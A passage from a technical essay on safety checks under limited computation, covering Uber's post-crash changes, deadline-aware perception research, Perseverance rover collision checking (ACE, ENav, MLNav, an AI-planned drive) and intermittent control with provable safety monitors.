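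The NTSB lists as contributing factors Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and insufficient protection against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that rarely fails. About five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one, and it rarely reviewed the recordings from the cameras facing them. The NTSB also cites Arizona's weak oversight of testing and the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. Action suppression is therefore a small part of the official explanation, but it relied on an operator whom Uber rarely checked.

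### What Uber changed

Uber shortened the suppression period in stages and then removed it. The software now braked even when braking could only make a collision less severe. It also kept an object's past positions when the classification changed, and treated crossing outside a crosswalk as a possible goal for a pedestrian. Uber changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. It also put a second operator back in the car and installed cameras that triggered a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds.

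Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the suppression. But it was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, compared with up to 45 mph in Tempe, so this result does not show that the false-alarm problem was solved at higher speeds. Uber also simulated the crash with its September 2018 software, which classified the pedestrian correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before, preventing the collision. The improvement came from better perception and prediction, so the simulation provides little evidence of what removing the suppression achieved.

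### Deadlines that depend on the situation

Uber's rule allowed one second for confirmation however close the hazard was. *D3* (Gog, Kalra and colleagues, 2022) describes driving software that keeps recalculating how long it can take to respond. A "deadline policy" sets a time limit for the whole chain from sensor reading to driving command, and divides it among the components. Each component then uses a method that fits its share of the time, such as a faster object detector or an anytime planner. If a component still misses its deadline, a handler immediately supplies a substitute, such as the previous plan adjusted to the car's current position. After several misses, the policy can trigger a simple manoeuvre such as braking or pulling over.

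A longer deadline is sometimes better than a shorter one. Gog and colleagues compare a fast detector that first recognises a pedestrian at 40 m with a slower one that does so at 72 m. At 7 m/s, the car needs 7.66 m to stop with the fast detector and 11.14 m with the slow one, so only the fast one lets it stop in time if someone steps out 10 m ahead. At 17 m/s, the car needs 43.43 m to stop even with the fast detector, which is more than that detector's 40 m range. The slow detector adds about half a second and raises the stopping distance to about 52 m, but this is well within its 72 m range.

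Gog and colleagues tested several ways of running the same software over 50 km of difficult simulated driving. The car had 78 collisions when components ran at fixed intervals long enough for their slowest cases, 36 when each component started as soon as its inputs arrived, 34 with the best fixed deadline, and 25 with changing deadlines. The paper's headline figure is the 68% reduction from 78 to 25, but most of that came from starting components as soon as their inputs arrived, which enforces no deadlines. The difference between the best fixed deadline and changing deadlines is small enough that chance could explain it. According to sysartifacts' *D3* page, evaluators reproduced the results on a machine that Gog and colleagues supplied.

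In one simulated scenario, a person stepped out from behind a truck in front of a car travelling at 12 m/s. The car avoided a collision with either a fixed deadline of 200 milliseconds or a varying deadline. Longer fixed deadlines made it react too late, and a 125-millisecond deadline failed because the less accurate detector did not pick up the person until they were 12 m away. At 13 m/s, every version collided. The car hit the person at 8.7 m/s with the varying deadline and at 7.4 m/s with the fixed 200-millisecond deadline.

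D3 can ensure that an answer arrives on time, but not that it is correct. The tested policy also sets its deadlines using the predicted paths of other road users. In Tempe the car's predictions were wrong until 1.2 seconds before impact, so a similar policy would probably not have shortened the deadline before then. *Energy-Efficient Adaptive System Reconfiguration for Dynamic Deadlines in Autonomous Driving* (2021) uses a simpler rule that shortens the deadline as the car goes faster, and it slows the processor to save energy when there is time to spare. Speed is much easier to measure than a pedestrian's intentions, but at 17 m/s this rule could exclude the slow detector, whose longer range the car needs at that speed.

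### Perception that can stop early

A detector that can stop partway gives the software more options than a few fixed versions would. *Anytime-Lidar* (Soyyigit, 2022) describes a detector that skips parts of its neural network when time is short and fills the gaps by estimating where previously detected objects have moved. This method relies on the kind of history that Uber's software discarded, and it cannot fill in an object that has only just appeared. *You Only Look Once at Anytime (AnytimeYOLO)* (2025) studies early exits, which are points inside an object detector where it can return a result without running its remaining layers.

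Other recent work measures how delay harms perception. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) proposes scores that take delay into account. It gives the example of one detector that scores 60.0 on a standard accuracy measure in 100 milliseconds and another that scores 61.0 in 500. At 43 mph, a car travels nearly 8 m farther before the second detector produces its result. The paper also finds that processing more lidar points does not always improve real-time detection. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Latency-aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving*, correct for delay by predicting where objects will be when the result is ready. On a small onboard computer, their system kept about 80% of the performance it had when delay was ignored.

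More computation can also make a braking decision worse. Pham Cong and Luong (2026), in *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, ran the same detectors on low- and high-resolution images and compared the driving decisions that followed. In one case, the detector found a bus in the high-resolution image that it had missed in the low-resolution one, but the software wrongly placed the bus in the car's path and braked hard. Across several datasets and driving systems, 34–62% of the switches to high resolution that changed a decision's score made it worse.

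On 850 recorded driving scenes, using high resolution for every frame did not reliably improve braking. An ideal selector that knew the results in advance could remove 31% of the braking error while using high resolution on at most one frame in five. Learned selectors achieved part of that gain, but most lost their advantage once Pham Cong and Luong counted the computation the selectors themselves used. The braking score combines insufficient braking, unnecessary braking and changes of command, so a worse score does not necessarily mean a more dangerous decision. The evaluation also scores each decision separately and limits average computation rather than the time for each frame, so it does not measure the harm done when a correct result arrives too late.

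## The Perseverance rover: a cheaper collision check that errs toward caution

NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in February 2021, chooses most of its own paths. IEEE Spectrum's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026) compares its computer to a late-1990s iMac. An exact collision check on every path the rover considers would take that computer far too long. Ariane's engineers left out some checks when they faced a similar shortage of computing power. The rover's designers instead used an approximate check, designed so that its errors should be false alarms rather than missed hazards.

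Time matters less on Mars than it did in Tempe. Almost nothing there moves, and the rover's top speed is 4.2 cm per second, so it can stop and compute for a minute without danger. But a missed hazard could end the mission because nobody can go there to repair the rover, whereas a slow check reduces driving time somewhat.

### Why the exact check takes too long

Perseverance has six wheels on a rocker-bogie suspension. On each side, a pivoting link called the bogie joins the middle and rear wheels, and a larger link called the rocker joins the bogie to the front wheel. A mechanism connects the two rockers so that when one tips up, the other tips down. The height and tilt of the rover's body therefore depend on where all six wheels touch the ground.

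To find out whether a rock would hit the rover's belly, a program has to work out how the rover would settle on the terrain. No general formula gives the answer, so the program starts from a guess, measures how badly the wheels fit the ground, adjusts the guess and repeats. Operators on Earth run such simulations before they send driving commands, but the rover's RAD750 processor is too slow to run them for every candidate path (Otsu, Matheron and colleagues, 2018, *Fast Approximate Clearance Evaluation for Rovers with Articulated Suspension Systems*). The exact check also takes longer on complex terrain, where the rover most needs it, because the program has to repeat these steps more times.

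NASA's earlier rovers avoided the simulation with a planner called GESTALT, which treated the rover as a point and enlarged every obstacle by the rover's radius. This is safe and fast, but it never lets the rover straddle a rock that would pass under its belly. GESTALT often finds no path where rocks cover 10% of the ground, and orbital images suggested that rocks covered up to 15–20% of Jezero crater, Perseverance's planned landing site.

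### From six boxes to a worst case

Otsu and colleagues' replacement is Approximate Clearance Evaluation (ACE). It does not work out where the rover would settle, only the limits within which it must settle. For one position and heading on a path, it takes four steps:

1. It draws a box on the map for each wheel, large enough to contain the wheel's contact with the ground at any possible suspension angle and tilt.
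2. It finds the lowest and highest ground in each box.
3. It passes these heights through the geometry of the suspension to get the lowest and highest possible values of the body's height, its tilt and each suspension angle.
4. It compares the worst values with fixed limits. The position fails if the clearance under the belly is too small, or if the tilt, a suspension angle or the possible drop of a wheel is too large.

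The third step needs no repetition because, within the suspension's mechanical limits, raising a wheel always moves a given joint in the same direction. The extremes therefore occur when each wheel is at its own highest or lowest point, which leaves eight combinations for the three wheels on one side. Where a result depends on the difference between two uncertain heights, ACE uses a rule from interval arithmetic:

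$$[a^-, a^+] - [b^-, b^+] = [a^- - b^+,\; a^+ - b^-].$$

In a small example, the rover's right wheels are on level ground, at height 0. On the left, a rock 20 cm high overlaps the front wheel's box, so that wheel may rest anywhere between 0 and 20 cm. The ground in the middle wheel's box is between 0 and 4 cm high, and the ground in the rear wheel's box is level. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that each pivot is halfway between the points it connects, and we ignore forward and backward tilt.

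The left bogie pivot is then between 0 and 2 cm high, and the left rocker pivot between 0 and 11 cm. The body, halfway between the left and right rocker pivots, is between 0 and 5.5 cm higher than on level ground. If those pivots are 1.5 m apart, the rover leans sideways by at most $\sin^{-1}(11/150)$, or 4.2 degrees.

Suppose the belly is 1 m wide and 60 cm above level ground, with a 30 cm rock beneath it. ACE combines the lowest body height with the greatest lean, which lowers one edge of the belly by about 4 cm, and calculates a worst-case clearance of about 26 cm. The real rover can't be in both states at once, because it leans only if its left wheels climb, and climbing raises the body by more than the lean lowers the edge. The true clearance is therefore never less than 30 cm. If the minimum clearance were 28 cm, ACE would reject this safe position. It can't accept an unsafe one as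 long as the true ground heights are within the bounds it started from.

### How fast and how cautious ACE is

One ACE run takes 10–15 milliseconds on the RAD750. On a Jetson TK1, a small commercial computer, it takes 11.2 microseconds. That is less than half the time needed to fit a plane to about 100 points of terrain, the simpler calculation GESTALT relied on. The time is the same on any terrain, so it is easy to plan for.

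In simulations with perfect maps, the rover's true state always stayed within ACE's bounds. The bounds are exact on flat ground and widen as the ground gets rougher. At one point in a simulated drive, ACE's bound on forward tilt was about 10 degrees when the true tilt was about 1 degree, because a large rock lay in a wheel's box but the wheel never climbed it.

The bounds were less reliable with real cameras. Otsu and colleagues drove a test rover called Athena for 130 m on a slope and found every measured quantity within its bounds in 98.74% of samples. In the rest, the tilt was outside by up to 3.2 degrees and the clearance by up to 12 mm, because the stereo cameras measured the ground's height inaccurately. Widening each box's height range by 15 mm at both ends brought all the samples within bounds. That margin is roughly the cameras' largest height error, but the researchers tested it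 on the same 130 m of driving, so other ground could require a larger one. Another test rover, with nearly the same suspension as Perseverance, also went outside the bounds occasionally during 42 days of trials, for similar reasons.

Because ACE is more cautious than the exact collision check it approximates, it produces longer paths. Otsu and colleagues simulated 20 m drives on 80 random terrains, using three planners that differed only in their collision check. Where rocks covered 15% of the ground, the planner with ACE reached the goal in at least 95% of runs, on paths 12% longer than a straight line. The exact check always succeeded, with almost no detour. At 20% rock cover, ACE's success rate fell sharply and its paths were 33% longer than a straight line. A version of GESTALT, the much more cautious check that ACE replaced, succeeded in only 40% of runs at 10% rock cover and in none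 at 15%.

### Sorting the paths before checking them

Even at 12 milliseconds per check, ACE is too slow to test every path the rover considers. Perseverance's planner, Enhanced AutoNav (ENav), considers 1,694 paths, each made up of one of 14 turns on the spot followed by two 3 m arcs, with 11 options for each arc. ACE tests a path every 25 cm, or 24 times over 6 m. Because many paths share their first arc, testing all of them would take only about 22,000 ACE runs, but that is still more than four minutes of computing for each plan.

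*MLNav* (Daftry, Abcouwer and colleagues, 2022) describes how ENav limits how often it runs ACE. ENav first scores every path on the time to reach the goal and the roughness of the ground. This score is quick to compute because it leaves out the rover's clearance. ENav then runs ACE on the paths in order of score, best first. It stops once at least one path has passed and it has made a set number of ACE runs, 275 by default, and then picks the best path that passed. The 275 runs take about 3.3 seconds, during which a moving rover travels 14 cm, and are enough to test about 11 complete paths.

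Once one path has passed, ENav behaves like an anytime algorithm. A small budget may make ENav miss a faster path further down the list, but it never makes the rover drive a path that ACE has not tested. If no path has passed after 275 runs, ENav keeps searching, which Daftry and colleagues call "overthinking". The rover may have to stop until the search succeeds.

### Predicting which paths will pass

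ENav's scores don't account for clearance, so the paths at the top of the list can all cross the same rock. MLNav adds a neural network that predicts, from the map of ground heights, the probability that ACE would find a collision at each point for each of eight headings. Daftry and colleagues trained the network on ACE's results for simulated terrain. The planner includes these predictions in its scores, then runs ACE from the top of the list as before.

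On new maps the network's predictions were 95.1% accurate. An error rate of almost 5% would be unacceptable in a final safety check, but here it only affects the order of the list. If the network wrongly favours a path, ACE rejects it and the search takes longer. If it wrongly marks down a good path, the rover may take a slower one. When a learned predictor is itself the final check, no later check catches its errors.

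Daftry and colleagues compared the planners on 1,500 simulated terrains. They called a terrain benign if its slope was less than 15 degrees and rocks covered at most 7% of the ground. They also ran both planners without the 275-run minimum, so that each search stopped at the first path that passed. The overthink rate is the share of plans that needed more than 275 runs.

| | ENav | MLNav | ENav, no minimum | MLNav, no minimum |
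|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, benign (%) | 100.0 | 99.5 | 99.4 | 99.9 |
| Success, complex (%) | 69.9 | 72.5 | 69.0 | 69.3 |
| ACE runs per plan, benign | 275 | 262 | 74 | 39 |
| ACE runs per plan, complex | 377 | 283 | 216 | 90 |
| Overthink rate, benign (%) | 5.3 | 2.2 | 4.7 | 1.2 |
| Overthink rate, complex (%) | 20 | 7.1 | 19 | 6.5 |

The clearest gain was a drop of about two thirds in overthinking on complex terrain. On benign terrain, MLNav succeeded in 99.5% of runs and ENav in 100.0%, but without the minimum MLNav's success rate was the higher of the two, which suggests that the difference is due to chance. Every failure was a timeout or a failure to find a path, and no run violated a safety limit. This is encouraging, but 1,500 runs without a violation would still be consistent with a true violation rate of about one in 500.

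MLNav can use the computation it saves to evaluate more kinds of path. With arcs of several lengths, it succeeded on 78.8% of complex terrains with 317 ACE runs per plan, still fewer than plain ENav's 377. Planning 9 m ahead instead of 6 m lowered the success rate to 59.9%, probably because errors in the map and in the rover's predicted position grow with distance.

Daftry and colleagues also simulated MLNav and ENav on terrain rebuilt from Perseverance's images of two real Mars drives. The mean number of ACE runs per plan fell from 284 with ENav to 42.7 with MLNav on one drive, and from 271 to 28.3 on the other, which the paper's summary describes as a tenfold reduction. Most of this reduction probably came from a change in the stopping rule. MLNav could stop at the first path that passed, while ENav evidently kept the usual minimum, since its averages are so close to 275. On benign simulated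 terrain, removing the minimum cut ENav's runs from 275 to 74, and adding the network reduced them to 39. The tests on real terrain also covered only about 30 m from one drive and 15 m from the other.

The network takes time to run. On complex terrain, MLNav without the minimum would save about 3.4 seconds of ACE runs per plan on a RAD750. Daftry and colleagues measured the network at 125 milliseconds on a Jetson TX2, their stand-in for future space computers. ACE runs about a thousand times slower on the RAD750 than on the Jetson TK1. If the network slowed down by the same factor, each prediction would take about two minutes, far longer than the time it saves. MLNav would probably make planning slower on today's rover.

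### What "guaranteed" assumes

Otsu and colleagues describe ACE's bounds as "guaranteed to be conservative", and Daftry and colleagues say that the safety of MLNav's chosen path is "always guaranteed", however poor the network's predictions. The design guarantees only that the chosen path has passed ACE. Whether the path is safe depends on the map, on how closely the rover follows the path, and on whether ACE checks for the dangers along it.

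The Athena trials show the effects of map errors. Averaging the cameras' measurements over a grid also smooths the map, which can make a sharp rock appear lower than it is. A height margin covers these errors only up to the size its designers allowed for. Ground the cameras cannot see is less of a problem, because the rover's driving software does not let it place a wheel on unknown terrain. ACE checks only positions 25 cm apart, so a guarantee for the whole path also requires showing that the ground between them is safe.

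If the wheels slip, the rover can end up somewhere ACE did not test. Otsu and colleagues say that the height bounds may have to allow for slipping, sinking and ground that gives way. During the drive, the rover compares how far its wheels have turned with how far it has moved according to its cameras (visual odometry), and stops if the slip exceeds a limit. This check serves as a runtime monitor for one of ACE's assumptions.

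Maimone, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Roving on the Edge*, describe how that monitor performed during the climb out of Jezero crater. On one hill that had looked easy, the soil was so loose that many drives ended early, even after operators had raised the slip limits. At another site, the rover slipped by more than 94% on slopes of about 20 degrees, and the team gave up on reaching the rocks there.

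The monitor can also fail. On one 75 m stretch, the ground was so featureless that visual odometry failed 34 times, 42% of all its failures on the mission up to December 2025. For the last drive there, operators switched off the usual response to these failures and required only one successful measurement every 20 m. They knew the ground was firm, and they chose 20 m because the rover is designed to be able to free itself after its wheels have turned that far without moving it forward. This is a sounder way to relax a check than Ariane's workload target, because the limit is based on what the vehicle can survive.

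Some hazards do not appear on a height map, so a smooth patch of deep sand could pass all of ACE's tests. Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues (2023) write in *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign* that the rover's software has "only a geometric understanding of the terrain", so people have to mark possible sand traps as areas to avoid.

In *Learning to Drive on Mars*, Chiu, Wilson and colleagues (2026) try to fill this gap with a model trained on 45 km of Perseverance's driving to predict from an image where the wheels will slip. Their version of ENav penalises paths through such places, excludes the worst places, and still runs ACE afterwards, so a model error cannot let through a path that ACE would reject. In tests on past drives, the model recognised about 70% of the terrain labelled unsafe. The researchers also tried it on a full-scale rover on Earth, but mostly on flat ground with large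 rocks, which ACE can already detect. Those trials therefore provide little evidence of how well the model would protect a rover from sand.

### The record on Mars

The fullest account of ENav's performance is a paper by Toupet, Ono and colleagues, published in *IEEE Transactions on Field Robotics* in November 2025. According to IEEE Spectrum's article about the paper, Perseverance had driven about 90% of its distance autonomously by October 2024, compared with about 6.2% for the earlier Curiosity rover. In April 2023, Perseverance drove 331.74 m autonomously in one Martian day. Maimone and colleagues report a newer record of 403 m, set in June 2025, and a total distance of 42.3 km by December 2025.

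Maimone and colleagues also put the autonomous share at more than 90%, but in their breakdown by driving mode, the rover drove only 75% of its distance in the mode that lets it steer around obstacles by itself. It drove another 23% in a mode that just follows the path sent from Earth. The higher figure is probably based on a broader definition of autonomous driving.

ACE and ENav account for only part of the gain in speed. Perseverance also has a second RAD750 and a special chip for processing images, and it can plan while it drives. Rankin and colleagues report that Curiosity paused for about two minutes at each step of autonomous driving, while Perseverance usually does not pause unless it has to steer. Its wheel motors, rather than its computers, now limit its speed. ENav made this possible by reducing computation while still checking the chosen path.

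The distance driven is weaker evidence about missed hazards. Operators choose routes that avoid the worst ground, mark areas to avoid and take over in some difficult places, so the 42 km driven tested ACE in combination with these precautions. For the 5 km journey that Rankin and colleagues describe, planners routed the rover around a field of sand ripples because the shorter route through it was riskier.

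### Drives planned with a language model

On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance drove 210 m and 246 m along routes planned by Claude, Anthropic's vision-language model. NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) explains that the model received orbital images and slope data, identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a route with waypoints, fixed points where the rover takes up new instructions. Human planners normally do this work, so the aim was to save their time, not the rover's computing.

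Before sending the commands to Mars, engineers ran them through a virtual copy of the rover and verified more than 500,000 variables. According to Universe Today's *NASA Let AI Drive The Perseverance Rover For Two Days*, they also tested the waypoints on a full-scale engineering model in JPL's Mars Yard. On Mars, the rover still chose its own path between waypoints, and NASA JPL's animation of the second drive shows it evaluating several options.

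As in MLNav, a learned model makes a proposal and the rover's own software checks the ground in front of the wheels. If the model had placed a waypoint behind a boulder, ENav could have steered around the boulder or stopped. But the rover relies on its route planners to recognise sand, and on these drives the language model did that job. NASA JPL describes the virtual test as a check that the commands were compatible with the rover's software, which would not necessarily reveal that a smooth slope was too loose to climb. If the model had overlooked such a slope, the rover's main protection would have been its slip limit, which stops a drive only after the wheels have begun to slip.

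## Adaptive cruise control: skipping the controller inside a proven safe region

Adaptive cruise control adjusts a car's speed to keep a safe distance from the vehicle in front. A cautious controller recalculates the acceleration at every step, although the car would often stay safe without a new calculation. In *Opportunistic Intermittent Control with Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2020) let a learned policy skip many of these calculations, and prove that the car stays safe however badly the policy chooses. Unlike Perseverance's planner, which still runs its collision check on every path the rover drives, this controller often does not run at all. The protection comes from a region of states that engineers calculate before the car sets off.

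### Three nested sets

The method applies to systems that change in fixed time steps according to a linear rule:

$$x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + w(t).$$

Here $x$ is the state (for the car, its speed and the gap to the vehicle in front), $u$ is the control input, $w$ is a disturbance, such as the front vehicle changing speed, and $A$ and $B$ are fixed matrices. The engineers must know the largest possible disturbance and already have a controller that keeps the system safe when it runs at every step. Skipping a step means applying $u = 0$ without running that controller.

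The proof uses three nested sets. The safe set $X$ contains $X_I$, a set that is invariant when the existing controller runs at every step. The strengthened safe set $X'$ consists of the states in $X_I$ from which one step with zero input ends in $X_I$ under any allowed disturbance.

A monitor measures the state at each step. If the state is in $X'$, the policy may run or skip the controller. Otherwise, the monitor runs the controller at every step until the state returns to $X'$.

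The theorem is that a system starting in $X_I$ stays safe under any skipping policy. If the system is in $X'$, its next state is in $X_I$ whether or not the controller runs. If it is in $X_I$ but outside $X'$, the controller has to run, and it keeps the system in $X_I$. So the system never leaves $X_I$, which is part of the safe set.

This argument does not depend on how the policy chooses when to skip. Even if the policy is half-trained or skips at every opportunity, its mistakes will waste only energy or computing time. The monitor blocks dangerous skips regardless of how much energy or computing time they would save.

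### An example by hand

Suppose the state is a single number that follows $x(t+1) = x + u + w$. The disturbance $w$ is between −1 and 1, the control input $u$ is between −2 and 2, and the safe range for $x$ is −5 to 5. The controller pushes $x$ towards zero, using as much input as it needs within that limit.

At $x = 5$, the controller applies −2, which brings the state to 3, and the worst disturbance then raises it to 4. The case at −5 is symmetric, so the controller always keeps the state in the safe range, and the invariant set is the whole range. Without control, the state moves by at most 1 per step. One skip is therefore safe when $|x|$ is at most 4, and two skips in a row are safe when $|x|$ is at most 3.

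If the disturbance is always +1 and the policy skips whenever it is allowed to, the state drifts from 4 to 5. The monitor then runs the controller, which brings the state back to 4, and the cycle repeats. Even in this worst case, the policy skips half the steps and the state never passes 5.

If the measurement of $x$ can be off by up to 0.5, a reading of 4 might mean a true value of 4.5, and a skip could take the state to 5.5. The monitor must therefore allow a skip only for readings up to 3.5.

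The limit also depends on which input the system applies during a skip. In their introduction, Huang and colleagues loosely describe $X'$ as the states where the system can accept any control input for one step, but their formal definition covers only zero input. In the example, an arbitrary input could move the state by 2 and the disturbance could move it by another 1, so the limit would fall from 4 to 2. An engineer who wanted a skip to repeat the previous command would have to recalculate $X'$.

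### Computing the sets

For a controller that multiplies the state by a fixed matrix $K$, Huang and colleagues use a known formula:

$$X_I = \alpha\left(W \oplus (A+BK)W \oplus \cdots \oplus (A+BK)^nW\right).$$

$W$ is the set of possible disturbances, and $\oplus$ combines two sets by adding every element of one to every element of the other. The formula adds up the effects of past disturbances, each reduced by the controller in the steps since it occurred. If the controller in the example halved $x$ at each step, the effects would be 1, ½, ¼ and so on, for a total of 2, so the smallest invariant set for that controller would be the range −2 to 2.

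In this example, the scaling factor $\alpha$ can enlarge the set to at most −4 to 4, where halving $x$ requires the maximum input of 2. The larger set allows skips for $|x|$ up to 3, compared with only 1 for the smaller set. Choosing the smallest set would give an equally valid proof but save far less computation.

The cruise control uses robust model predictive control (MPC). MPC plans over a short horizon, carries out the first step of the plan and plans again. The robust version tightens the limits on later steps to leave room for disturbances. If every plan must end in a region where a simpler controller can hold the system, then all the states from which the planning problem has a solution form an invariant set. This is because, after carrying out the first step of a plan, the controller can add one step of the simpler controller to the end of what remains and have a valid plan for the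 next step.

The engineers compute $X'$ from $X_I$ before the system operates. They first shrink $X_I$ by the largest disturbance, so in the example the range −5 to 5 becomes −4 to 4. They then find the states from which the system enters this smaller set under zero input. The sets have flat faces, so during operation the monitor only tests one linear inequality per face.

### The cruise-control experiments

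Huang and colleagues tested the method in SUMO, a traffic simulator. The car had to keep a gap of 120 to 180 while the front vehicle's speed varied between 30 and 50 (the paper gives no units). In the main experiment, the front vehicle's speed followed a regular wave with small random variations. The researchers simulated 100 steps from each of 500 random starting states and compared three versions of the cruise control: one ran MPC at every step, one skipped MPC whenever the monitor allowed it, and one used the learned policy.

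The policy is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and error from a numerical reward. The network takes the current state and recent disturbances as input. The reward penalises control effort and leaving $X'$, so the policy can learn to run the controller early if that will allow more skips later.

Compared with running MPC at every step, skipping at every opportunity reduced fuel use by 16.28% on average, and the learned policy reduced it by 23.83%. The learned policy skipped 79.4 of every 100 MPC computations. It probably saved more fuel because it could anticipate the front vehicle's regular speed changes, while the simple rule ran MPC only after the car had left $X'$.

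In further tests, the savings grew when the front vehicle's speed stayed in a narrower range or followed a more regular pattern. As an exception to this trend, the policy still saved a significant amount of fuel when the front vehicle's speed jumped at random. Huang and colleagues suspect that MPC performs poorly in that case because its predictions are inaccurate, so some of the saving may reflect a weak baseline.

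### What the monitor costs

Testing the state and running the policy took 0.02 seconds per step on average, and MPC took 0.12 seconds. If the policy skips a fraction $s$ of the steps, the share of computing time saved is

$$s - \frac{0.02}{0.12}.$$

With $s = 0.794$, the saving is about 63%, which the paper rounds to 60%. A policy that skipped fewer than one step in six would increase the total computing time. The method is therefore useful for slow controllers such as MPC, but not for one that only multiplies the state by a matrix. The calculation also leaves out the computing time for perception. The monitor needs a new measurement at every step, so a car that measures the gap by running a neural network on camera images still has to run that network when it skips the controller.

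The control period in the experiments is 0.1, presumably in seconds, so MPC alone, at an average of 0.12 seconds per step, already takes longer than one period. Skipping reduces the average computing time to about 0.045 seconds per step, well within the period. But on steps where the controller runs, the monitor adds to the computing time, for a total of about 0.14 seconds. The controller has to run outside $X'$, so computing takes longest in the states where a timely control input matters most.

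The theorem assumes that the controller's answer is ready when the step begins. If it arrives one step late at $x = 5$ in the hand example, the disturbance can push the state to 6. The simulation could wait for MPC to finish, but a real car would need a faster computer or a proof that also covers steps where MPC misses its deadline.

### What the proof assumes about the car

Skipping is as safe as running the controller at every step while disturbances stay within the assumed bound, but it leaves less protection if that bound is wrong. In the hand example, a controller that runs at every step keeps the state within the safe range even if disturbances reach 2, twice the assumed maximum. With skipping allowed up to $|x| = 4$, a disturbance of 1.5 can push the state to 5.5, outside that range.

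The cruise-control model also assumes very strong brakes. If its units are metres and seconds, the control input can change the car's speed by up to 40 m/s every second, which would be more than four times the braking police measured for the Volvo in Tempe. With realistic brakes, the car would have to start braking much earlier, so the invariant set would probably be smaller and the policy could skip less often. The fuel and computing savings may therefore not carry over to a real car.

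The monitor also needs the exact state, or at least a bound on the measurement error. In *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025) observe that real systems often have only noisy or estimated states. They add a correction to the safety condition that can be designed without knowing the size of the error. This makes a controller more robust but does not provide the limit that a skipping monitor needs. In the hand example, the engineer could calculate the limit of 3.5 only because the maximum error was known.

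The cruise control has two state variables, which keeps its sets small enough to compute. A drone has at least twelve, for its position, its orientation and their rates of change. General methods for nonlinear systems often divide the state space into a grid. With 100 divisions per variable, the grid has 10,000 cells for the car and $10^{24}$ for the drone. Huang and colleagues' formulas avoid a grid but work only for linear systems. A follow-up, *Energy-Efficient Control Adaptation with Safety Guarantees for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), includes a nonlinear oscillator, though its learned policy switches between controllers instead of skipping one.

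### Event-triggered and self-triggered control

Other control engineers save computation by holding the last control input for longer. In event-triggered control, the system monitors its state and recomputes the input when the state meets a specified condition. In self-triggered control, it uses the latest measurement and a model to schedule the next computation. Huang and colleagues' monitor resembles an event trigger, but it applies zero input between computations and lets a policy decide whether to take each opportunity to skip.

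In the hand example, a self-triggered version at $x = 2$ can schedule three skips, because the state cannot pass 5 in that time. It doesn't need to measure anything until the skips end. An event-triggered version measures $x$ at every step, but if the disturbances are small, it may go much longer than three steps before it has to run the controller.

If each disturbance were 1.5 instead of the assumed maximum of 1, the self-triggered version would drift from 2 to 6.5 before measuring again. The event-triggered version would measure 3.5, then 5, and run the controller in time. The self-triggered version has this weakness because it relies on a model to predict the event. *On the robustness of self-triggered sampling of nonlinear control systems* (2015) identifies the weakness and proposes a version that tolerates some model error.

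Research on both approaches first aimed at stability, meaning that the system settles at a target. A stable system can still break a safety limit on the way there. *Safety-Critical Event Triggered Control via Input-to-State Safe Barrier Functions* (Taylor, Ong and colleagues, 2020) shows that a trigger designed for stability can also become impossible to run when engineers adapt it for safety.

A typical stability trigger lets the state move away from its last measured value by an amount that shrinks as the system approaches its target. The system also slows down near the target, so the time between updates stays above a fixed minimum. A safety trigger built the same way allows less movement as the system approaches the edge of its safe set, but the system can still move fast along that edge. In Taylor and colleagues' counterexample, a point circles inside a disc while drifting outwards.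 Its distance from the edge shrinks towards zero but its speed does not, so the trigger requires updates at ever shorter intervals, eventually shorter than any real computer can achieve.

Their remedy requires the controller to push the system back inwards at the edge with at least a fixed strength $d$. The time between updates is then never less than

$$\tau = \frac{\sigma d}{LF},$$

where $F$ is the system's greatest speed, $L$ measures how strongly an error in the state affects the safety condition, and $\sigma$ is a design setting between 0 and 1. A system that can move twice as fast needs a computer that can respond in half the time. If the controller does not push inwards strongly enough, the engineer can guarantee a slightly larger set instead, and a larger enlargement gives a longer minimum time. To keep the system within its true limits, the engineer would have to start from a smaller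 safe set.

Huang and colleagues use fixed time steps, so the intervals cannot keep getting shorter. Fixed steps also mean that their theorem guarantees safety only at each step, so a continuous system could violate a limit between steps.

### Safety for nonlinear systems

Skipping can also be safe in nonlinear systems. *Stability and Safety through Event-Triggered Intermittent Control* (2022) applies its method to spacecraft, switching the controller off deep inside the safe set because the spacecraft needs time to reach the boundary from there.

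*Hierarchical Event-Triggered Systems* (Ong, Mazo and Ames, 2024) gives the closest nonlinear counterpart of the any-policy theorem. An event trigger guarantees safety, and a learned policy sets a deadline for the next update. The system updates when the trigger fires or the deadline arrives, whichever comes first, so the policy can make an update happen earlier but can't delay it past the trigger. Any policy is therefore safe, as long as its deadlines stay above a fixed minimum and the trigger is valid.

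Ong and colleagues simulated a satellite that fires its thruster to stay within a safe range of distances from the asteroid Itokawa. They wanted to use the thruster less often, not to save computation. They scored each policy by adding up the waiting times between 50 firings, giving later waits less weight. The learned policy averaged 4,422 hours, compared with 2,653 for a policy that always waited as long as the trigger allowed. The learned policy sometimes fired early to keep the satellite away from the boundary, so that it could safely wait longer between firings. From one starting distance near the boundary, the learned policy scored 4,644 hours and the other scored 110.

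*Learning When to Act* (2026) trains a policy to choose both the control input and the time until the next update, and adds a safety layer that can override the timing. A comparison policy had no override, only a training penalty based on the same safety condition. Its violation rate was up to 35%, even though it updated more often, with average intervals 21–52% shorter.

Some recent methods calculate the safe interval directly. *HJB-based online safety-embedded critic learning for uncertain systems with self-triggered mechanism* (Shangguan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calculates two time limits from each measurement, one for stability and one for safety, and uses the shorter. The method handles nonlinear systems with unknown constants, which it estimates during operation. The proof requires that these estimates converge and that the engineer knows how sharply the system's behaviour can change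 with its state. The model has no outside disturbances, so the guarantee does not cover a gust of wind, for example.

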